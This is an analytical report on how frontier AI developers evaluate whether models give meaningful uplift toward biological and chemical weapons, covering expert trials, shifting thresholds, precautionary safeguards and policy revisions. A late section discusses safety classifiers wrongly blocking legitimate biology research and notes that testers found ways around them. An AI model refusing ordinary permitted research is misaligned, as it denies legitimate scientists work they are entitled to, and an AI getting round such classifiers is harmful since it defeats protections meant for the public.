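In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it did not release to the public. The result would have met the old warning threshold but fell well short of the new one. People with the model did significantly better than a control group of six, but none of them wrote a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures.

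There is a good case for the new line. If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 would mean a 75% chance of avoiding each one and a chance of 0.75^18, or about one in 180, of avoiding them all. A model could therefore cross the old line while workable protocols were still very rare. At an average of 1.8, the chance of avoiding all 18 failures is 0.9^18, or about 15%.

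But 15% is high for a warning. By the time a model reached the new line, about one trained biologist in seven might be able to write a protocol without a critical failure. The true share would probably be higher, because some people make far fewer mistakes than others. Anthropic could deal with both problems by setting a line for the share of protocols with no critical failures and recruiting enough people to measure it.

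Anthropic announced the change two months before it published the Mythos Preview result, but after Opus 4.5 had come close to one of the old thresholds. Even a well-founded revision makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a later model meets the standard because it is safe or because the standard has become easier to meet.

The procedure in this trial is difficult but already published. Anthropic listed the trial under the higher threshold for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. By April it instead listed the trial as evidence about known weapons, and it needed other tests to assess novel weapons.

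### Tests of new ideas

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours to write reports on novel biological procedures. Some could use a model and others had only the internet. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable only if the groups differed significantly and there were at least some complete successes. Those with a model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

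Anthropic also found no significant difference between people using Opus 4.5 and people using Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence that the two models were equally helpful, because even with ten people in each group, a trial would usually detect a difference only if it were at least about 1.25 standard deviations.

In April, ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one plan was both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out, with results distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan met both conditions. A threshold based on the best plan suits this risk better than one based on the average. But because all ten biologists had the model, graders had to estimate how much it had contributed.

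Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to question Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 4 meant the model gave rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have taken 4s from at least a third of the specialists as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached the higher threshold. The median rating was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

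The specialists consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios, unlike the ten biologists without weapons expertise. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview multiplied abilities people already had. This was reassuring about people without weapons expertise, but less so about state programmes, whose staff may have a good deal of it. Nobody measured what the specialists could have done without the model, so it is unknown how much the model multiplied their abilities.

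### How the findings became less certain

Anthropic has not found that any of the models below crossed the higher threshold, but its confidence has declined.

| Model | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Ruled out with confidence | Short computational tasks; outside experts |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Not crossed, but "less clear" than Anthropic would like | Virology protocol trial; expert questioning |
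| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | "short of" the threshold, with a narrowing margin | Two trials with PhD biologists; expert questioning |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not crossed | Scenario trial; expert ratings |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" | Team exercises; expert questioning; design tests |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Not crossed | Comparison with Mythos 5 |

The Opus 4.5 card described the margin in two different ways. In the chapter on its tests, Anthropic judged current models to be "significantly far away" from the threshold, but in the summary it said that a clear finding might soon be difficult or impossible. The summary fits the evidence better. Anthropic also reported that a biosecurity expert who questioned the model for two days found some of its ideas for new threats credible, which had not happened with earlier models. Anthropic treated this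 as a preliminary warning sign.

By June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the card for Mythos 5 and a more restricted public version of the same model, describes the exercise that produced the strongest sign of this. Six biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in three pairs and a general microbiologist in the other three.

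Two of the three generalist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs. Anthropic took this to suggest that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With so few pairs, the result could easily be luck. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two of six places 20% of the time, and they would sometimes do so even if it gave specialists a modest advantage. Because every pair had the model, the exercise also did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

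Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Their average of 72.5 days is about 36 times as long as the pairs had. The graders based their estimates on the finished plans, which is much less reliable than timing a comparison group. But even if they overestimated the time fivefold, the pairs would have worked about seven times as fast as people without AI.

The weapons exercises gave a less worrying result. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a catastrophic scenario, and all five plans had critical gaps. In a separate chemical trial, seven PhD chemists using the model did significantly better than three using only the internet, and graders mostly rated the model's help as moderate.

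Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the higher threshold, mainly because the model rarely produced new approaches and often accepted a user's flawed assumptions. The company also argued that models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the most from them takes scientific skill, experience with language models and repeated attempts. The argument about skill and experience is weak for a state programme, which could hire people who have both.

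The May rewrite of the threshold also mattered, because a model that makes good teams much better without replacing a scarce specialist could meet the old description of help but not the new one. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

A later model, Mythos 5.1, received the same negative finding in September 2026. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that most of Anthropic's case depended on weaknesses that people found when questioning the model, and that these tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. A panel this small could easily lack anyone who knows enough to notice a particular danger.

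### Clearing a model by comparison

Trials with experts are slow, so Anthropic does not run them for every model. Anthropic explained in its card for Opus 5 that it may omit them for a model that is not its most capable, because the trials are unlikely to change the assessment. It had already found Mythos 5 to be below the threshold. It judged Opus 5 to be weaker than Mythos 5 in biology, and so concluded that Opus 5 was also below the threshold.

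The reasoning holds if Mythos 5 was below the threshold and Opus 5 is no more capable in the relevant ways. Comparing the two models saves experts' time for the models most likely to be dangerous. It also avoids having to choose a cutoff for each test, because testers only have to judge which model is stronger.

However, any error in the first assessment carries over. If there was a 20% chance that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, an equally capable model would have the same 20% chance. Clearing ten more such models by comparison would not reduce that chance, because all eleven findings would depend on the same judgement. A clearly weaker model would be less likely to have crossed it, but the evidence that Opus 5 was weaker was not strong, since it included only a few long runs and small differences in test scores.

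The assessments of earlier models show how such an error could arise. Part of the evidence on Opus 4 was that it failed short computational biology tasks. Opus 4.6 passed the lower line on all six of these tasks, and Anthropic later dropped them because of concerns about how they were specified and scored. It said the dropped tests had played only a very limited role in past decisions. If a flawed test had played a large role, the flaw would also have affected the assessment of every model that Anthropic cleared by comparison.

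Small gains in capability can also add up if testers compare each model only with the one before, as with Meta's moving baseline. This can't happen if every new model is truly no more capable than one fixed reference model. On SecureBio's creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, Opus 4.1 scored 49%, Opus 4.5 52% and Opus 4.6 60%. No step was larger than eight points, but the score rose by a third in nine months.

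The risk of releasing a model also depends on who can use it and what safeguards it has, so comparing two models' abilities is not enough to compare their release risks. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners and gave the public version extra filters on advanced biology. It gave Opus 5 the same class of protections as the older Opus 4.8. Justifying that choice requires evidence that Opus 5 is weak enough to go without the extra filters. Evidence that it is no more capable than Mythos 5 would not show this, because Mythos 5 was itself released with tighter restrictions.

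### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading developers have published less evidence of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. That trial was the planning exercise for the lower threshold, so it provides little evidence about help to experts or states. The comparison evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4.

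OpenAI's Critical threshold covers both models that help experts and models that do the whole job themselves. Testing for the first would require trials like Anthropic's, and for the second, a test with automated laboratory equipment. The robot experiment with GPT-5 shows that a harmless version of the second test is possible, but it was designed to improve a procedure, not to test this threshold.

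GPT-5.5 outscored almost every expert on SecureBio's question sets, and scores that high cannot show that a model would fail to help an expert. The biological tests that OpenAI used to help rule out the Critical level for GPT-5.5 would therefore need to go beyond such question sets. A convincing case would have to depend on weaknesses in longer work, such as planning a project and correcting mistakes.

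Google DeepMind's only published threshold for these weapons does not cover help to a well-resourced state programme. If one of the company's models greatly helped such a programme but added little for anyone else, the company would have no published threshold to guide its response.

### Should experts come first?

Most public trials have studied novices, but there is a case for studying experts first. An expert can already manage most of the steps towards a weapon, so a little help with the remaining obstacle may be enough. Experts can also get more out of a model because they notice its mistakes. Chemists who questioned Mythos 5 found that it was more capable when its users had more expertise. By contrast, novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues often did worse than the models they consulted.

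On this view, AI would give dangerous help to experts sooner than to novices, and experts could make worse weapons. The contrast between the specialists and the other biologists who used Mythos Preview supports the first point. OpenAI's 2024 trial also supports it, but only weakly, because the results were so uncertain.

Experts may have less to gain from a model than novices do. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may simply miss its errors outside their own field. In the crop exercise, too, the model seemed to help generalists catch up with specialists. A trial with experts could therefore find no uplift even if the model helps less experienced people a great deal.

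The other reply is about numbers. Far more people lack expertise than have it, and few experts want to make a weapon. The balance can be worked out for invented figures:

| Attackers | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Extra successes expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert groups | 2 | Rises from 10% to 15% | 0.1 |
| Novices | 100 | Rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 |

The model adds the same number of successful attacks in both rows. If an expert group's weapon would kill ten times as many people, help to experts would cause ten times as much extra harm. But if there were also 1,000 attempts by novices instead of 100, the extra harm from the two groups would be equal again. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to say which group matters more.

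Early warning is a stronger reason to start with experts. They can recognise a model's first useful contributions before novices can act on them, and a few experts can do this in days. A developer would still need trials with novices, because a model that is no help to experts may still give novices knowledge that experts already have.

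## How developers decided without a clear result

Developers had to release their models or hold them back before anyone could answer these questions. They risked either adding safeguards that a model did not need or leaving out safeguards that it did.

### Two possible mistakes

| | Model is below the threshold | Model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | Extra cost, and some legitimate research blocked | Protection against misuse |
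| Ordinary safeguards | No extra cost | Higher chance of a catastrophic attack |

Adding unnecessary safeguards is a much less serious mistake than leaving out necessary ones. If the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, the developer has spent money on computing and staff, and some scientists have had harmless questions refused, but the developer can then remove the safeguards. If necessary safeguards are missing, the result could be an attack that kills thousands of people, which nobody can undo.

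Suppose p is the chance that a model is above the threshold, B is the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C is what the safeguards cost. They are worth having if

p × B > C, or p > C/B

In an invented example, safeguards cost $50 million a year. A model above the threshold would raise the yearly chance of an attack by one percentage point, the attack would do $100 billion of damage, and the safeguards would remove half of the added risk. If the model is above the threshold, the safeguards therefore prevent an expected $500 million of damage a year. They are worth their cost if there is more than a 10% chance that the model is above the threshold, so a developer could be right to use them even if it thought the model was probably below it.

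Whether the safeguards are justified depends heavily on estimates that nobody can check. If the model would raise the yearly chance of an attack by five percentage points, a 2% chance that it is above the threshold would be enough to justify them. If it would raise the chance by only a tenth of a point, the safeguards would just break even if the developer were certain that the model was above the threshold. Nobody can determine from the published trials which case applies.

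The same rule shows when more testing is worthwhile. Suppose the developer puts the chance at 40%, the break-even point is 10%, and the most reassuring result from a trial would lower the chance to 20%. The developer would keep the safeguards whatever the result, so it would have little reason to run the trial for this decision, though it might still run it to learn about future models.

### Anthropic's three models

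Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 with its ordinary safeguards because it judged that the model was far enough below the lower threshold. But it had seen some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons, and expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. After the launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger safeguards even if it had not yet determined that they were needed. It wanted them to be ready in time and expected to improve them through use.

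That next model was Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had already decided to act without proof that it was dangerous. In the planning trial, people using Opus 4 scored just below Anthropic's threshold. The model also clearly beat Sonnet 3.7 on some of the other tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. It added classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. It also put in place more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered all four CBRN domains.

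The test results mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with ordinary safeguards. Anthropic described Sonnet 4's gains over Sonnet 3.7 as noteworthy but modest, and said they did not approach the level of concern. Releasing Sonnet 4 this way was the riskier of the two decisions. The model had scored above the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and both of its results on the long virology tasks were in the range that called for more evaluation. Anthropic had good evidence that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but less evidence about how far below the threshold it was.

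### OpenAI

In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It did the same with GPT-5 soon afterwards. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the High threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026.

This wording is close to Anthropic's, and readers can easily mistake it for a finding that a model is dangerous. Anterola and colleagues themselves list the lower threshold as "declared crossed" for Opus 4, though they note that this was provisional and precautionary. Anthropic had said only that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold.

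OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025 after judging that the model stayed below High even with further training. A mistake in either direction has more serious consequences for an open-weight model. OpenAI cannot put lasting safeguards on such a model, so treating gpt-oss-120b as High would probably have meant not releasing it. OpenAI also could not have reversed the release if its judgment had been wrong.

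### Google DeepMind

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind described "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which a model reaches when it might cross the full threshold before the next round of tests. An alert therefore means that a model may soon be dangerous, or may already be. The company reported such an early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind assessed a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, as not having reached the full CBRN threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can reach the alert level and stay below the full threshold. But Google DeepMind defines the full threshold by expected harm, and in its Gemini 3 Pro report it called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" for lack of historical and empirical data. It used them mainly to decide which scenarios to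 study first. The finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the full threshold therefore cannot be much more certain than those estimates.

A test result matters less if the developer adds safeguards without waiting for it. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a threshold, as part of ordinary development. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

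Adding levels makes each mistake less serious, because a model placed one level too low misses only one step of protection. But it also gives developers more thresholds to judge models against, and tests that are unclear near one threshold will probably be unclear near the others.

### Amazon

Amazon's first published result was also inconclusive. For *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked Nova Premier 120 biology questions, and three experts scored each answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. Amazon planned more rigorous tests for later models. Under Anthropic's rule at the time, a finding like this might have required stronger safeguards,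 because it does not show that a model is well below the threshold.

Amazon acted on a positive result for a later model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that a trial with nearly 800 participants found meaningful uplift in the radiological domain, while the model stayed below the overall CBRN threshold. Amazon improved its filters and monitoring for the relevant topics. Gupta and colleagues may be describing the same trial, since they also found uplift only in the radiological domain, but they give the number of participants as 527. They also report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds when retested.

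Amazon's response was less burdensome than a broad precaution because the company could aim the safeguards at one domain. But this approach requires the company to find the uplift first, and its rule for declaring uplift could easily miss a real effect. Amazon also took the results in the other three domains as confirming that its existing safeguards worked. The trial could not show this unless it also tested a version without safeguards, since a model that knows too little to help would give the same result.

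### Has anyone confirmed a precaution?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have since confirmed that a model it safeguarded as a precaution had crossed the lower threshold, or to have removed the safeguards. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it would keep testing the model and might remove the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. In September 2025 it still called the safeguards precautionary. By April 2026 it was applying the lower threshold to newer models, and thought the threshold was too loosely worded to judge with confidence whether a model had crossed it.

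Anthropic's current policy makes a withdrawal unlikely, because it commits the company to maintain or improve the protections it introduced with Opus 4. This is reasonable, since newer models are more capable and proving an old model was safe would change little. But it also means that nobody will learn from these cases how often precaution was necessary, because the public record would look the same whether Opus 4 was above the threshold or well below it.

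### The change in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's original policy named tests in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped them and required a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The change log shows that the policy already lacked named tests when Anthropic assessed Opus 4, although Anterola and colleagues present their absence as new in the 2026 policy.

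The second step came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised the policy. Until then, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. In the new version, it keeps the existing safeguards for the lower threshold but turns some stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company considers the models' abilities, the possible attackers and the safeguards together, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the argument depends heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also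 approve.

Anthropic gave biology as an example of why it made the change. The results there no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. A company can protect its own model as a precaution when the risk is uncertain, but Anthropic found that this uncertainty gave it only a weak case for persuading others.

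Developers have good reasons not to fix the tests in advance. Models saturate them quickly, and Anthropic argues that a fixed test can miss new dangers or be stricter than the actual threshold. For example, if scoring above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test had automatically required stronger safeguards, Anthropic would have had to apply them to Sonnet 3.7, which it judged safe enough without them. Anthropic's most accurate tests also change so often that asking the board to approve each one in advance had become impractical.

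Dropping the fixed safeguards for future levels may also make a developer more honest about whether its model has crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because doing so would have required very burdensome measures or even a pause. Anthropic found the safeguards for the lower threshold manageable, but it feared that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for higher levels. It quoted RAND's view that the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft is "currently not possible".

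The main argument against the change is that outsiders can't check an overall judgement if they don't know what would have changed it. Anyone can see whether a company kept to a rule that people using a model must average under 50%. But if the company says that all the evidence together makes the risk acceptable, a critic can dispute that conclusion but can't show that the company broke its own rule.

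Outside review could make up for this, but the policy requires it only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the published version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. If a model had not crossed that unrelated threshold, Anthropic could remove most of the biological evidence from its report without having to commission a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, and since July 2026 Anthropic has had to disclose each removal. Williams and Freund still think the new system relies largely on a company "grading its own homework".

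A developer could keep most of the advantages of both systems by setting a line for each test shortly before running it and publishing the line with the result. It could then replace the test when models saturate it. Anthropic did something like this in its trials with expert biologists. It later moved one of the warning lines, and outsiders could question the change because Anthropic had published both versions.

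### What the reports leave out

Even the most detailed reports leave much of the reasoning unclear. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed reporting standard, has 28 criteria developed with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and other organisations. Under the standard, a report should say how the developer ran each test, how people performed on it, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It should also say what evidence would have overturned the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. The standard covers only how well a developer reports its tests, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test.

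*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies could object before publication. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have changed its conclusion.

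| Report | Most criteria met, at least partly, for any one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

(The totals differ because some criteria do not apply to every test.)

Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so most other companies probably did worse. All three came out before the standard did, so the developers could not have used it. The reports' scores do not cover trials with people or reports from 2026.

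Readers can reach a different conclusion when a developer's report leaves out a harder test or human scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one right option per question, so there appeared to be no progress. When SecureBio tested both models on the harder version that it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although for one test the experts had taken a harder version.

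Developers have good reason to omit some details, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that they give such details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it. Someone outside the company can then check the work, but readers have to trust the independent body, which needs the expertise and time to examine the evidence and the freedom to criticise it. Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out the number of people in a trial or what a margin of error represents.

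Comparing companies' policies does not solve the problem. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical minimum for biological risk and found the public evidence too thin to support one. Gupta and colleagues compared other organisations' frameworks with Amazon's criteria. They found that OpenAI's framework clearly covers novices but only partly covers expert-level instruction, because it refers to access to expert knowledge and not to the quality of the teaching. The distinction is useful, but the comparison uses Amazon's own criteria as the standard.

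### Paying for more evidence

Developers have also responded to unclear results by funding research. In September 2025 Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The study was probably the Active Site trial. Results from such a study come too late to guide decisions about the models it tests, but they can inform later decisions.

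Government testing can add information that companies do not have. Anthropic lets institutes in the United States and Britain test models before release, and says that governments know more about what attackers intend and can do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advised the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to identify the outcomes that matter most, then the abilities that would contribute to them, before building tests. Companies already run many complex biosecurity tests, so governments would add more by testing the links between a score and an actual attack than by repeating those tests.

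In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes it as an independent nonprofit, to which OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. Their contributions include model usage credits, access to restricted models and technical support. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research.

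The lab is unlikely to settle soon whether models cross the thresholds, because it will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This work could still make the decisions easier, because better defences would reduce the harm from an attack if a developer wrongly left out a safeguard. If the lab later tests models for uplift, it would have a conflict of interest, because it relies on the companies for access and credits.

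The UK's AI Security Institute will receive an extra £120 million for testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Even with this money, the institute will need access to models early enough for its results to affect their release.

### Objection: safeguards block useful research

Many scientists study dangerous diseases to prevent them, and their questions can look like an attacker's. When Anthropic introduced its classifiers, it said some false alarms were inevitable. It had greatly reduced them during development and expected them to affect only a narrow range of requests.

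A classifier with a low error rate can produce many false alarms because attackers are rare. Suppose that one in a million conversations about biology comes from an attacker, and that the classifier wrongly blocks one legitimate conversation in a thousand. It will block about 1,000 legitimate conversations for every attacker's conversation it screens. Some of the blocked users will rephrase the question or use another source, and others will lose a useful answer.

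The usual remedy is to exempt trusted users. Anthropic does this for organisations it has an established relationship with, after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. The UK lab will get similar access to restricted models. This works well for large institutions. A new company, an independent researcher or a small university abroad will find it harder to qualify, so the precautions will probably burden them most.

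This objection is strongest if the added risk is very small, because research is then lost for almost no benefit, and weaker if even a few attackers would gain substantially. Defenders of precaution can also point out that developers can make classifiers more accurate over time without removing them, and Anthropic said it would use feedback from users to do so. Developers would help to settle the matter by publishing how often their classifiers block legitimate biologists, as well as how many attacks their safeguards stop.

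### Objection: thresholds bend under commercial pressure

Other critics think developers are not cautious enough, because the companies that set the thresholds lose money if a model crosses them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Most of the twelve policies they examined used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%.

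California's law may encourage developers to word their frameworks vaguely. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A violation is much harder to prove if the developer promised to act "as appropriate" than if it promised to stop at an exact score.

Williams and Freund were also worried when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, because this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They later took a more positive view, partly because the old commitment had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it was unlikely to keep.

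The decisions at the lower threshold are some evidence against the simplest version of this criticism, that commercial pressure decided everything. Anthropic and OpenAI could have used the unclear results as a reason to do nothing. Instead, both accepted extra costs for models they had not shown to be dangerous, and Anthropic kept its safeguards for the lower threshold when it loosened other commitments.

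But precaution can also suit a company that wants to release a model on time. Anthropic's policy at the time let it release Opus 4 while it was still evaluating whether the model needed the safeguards. Waiting for an answer could have caused a long delay. This approach is good for the public only if the safeguards work, so testing them becomes as important as testing the model. Anthropic's own testing found a few potentially effective ways around its classifiers. The company said it had fixed these, but warned that no classifier is perfect.
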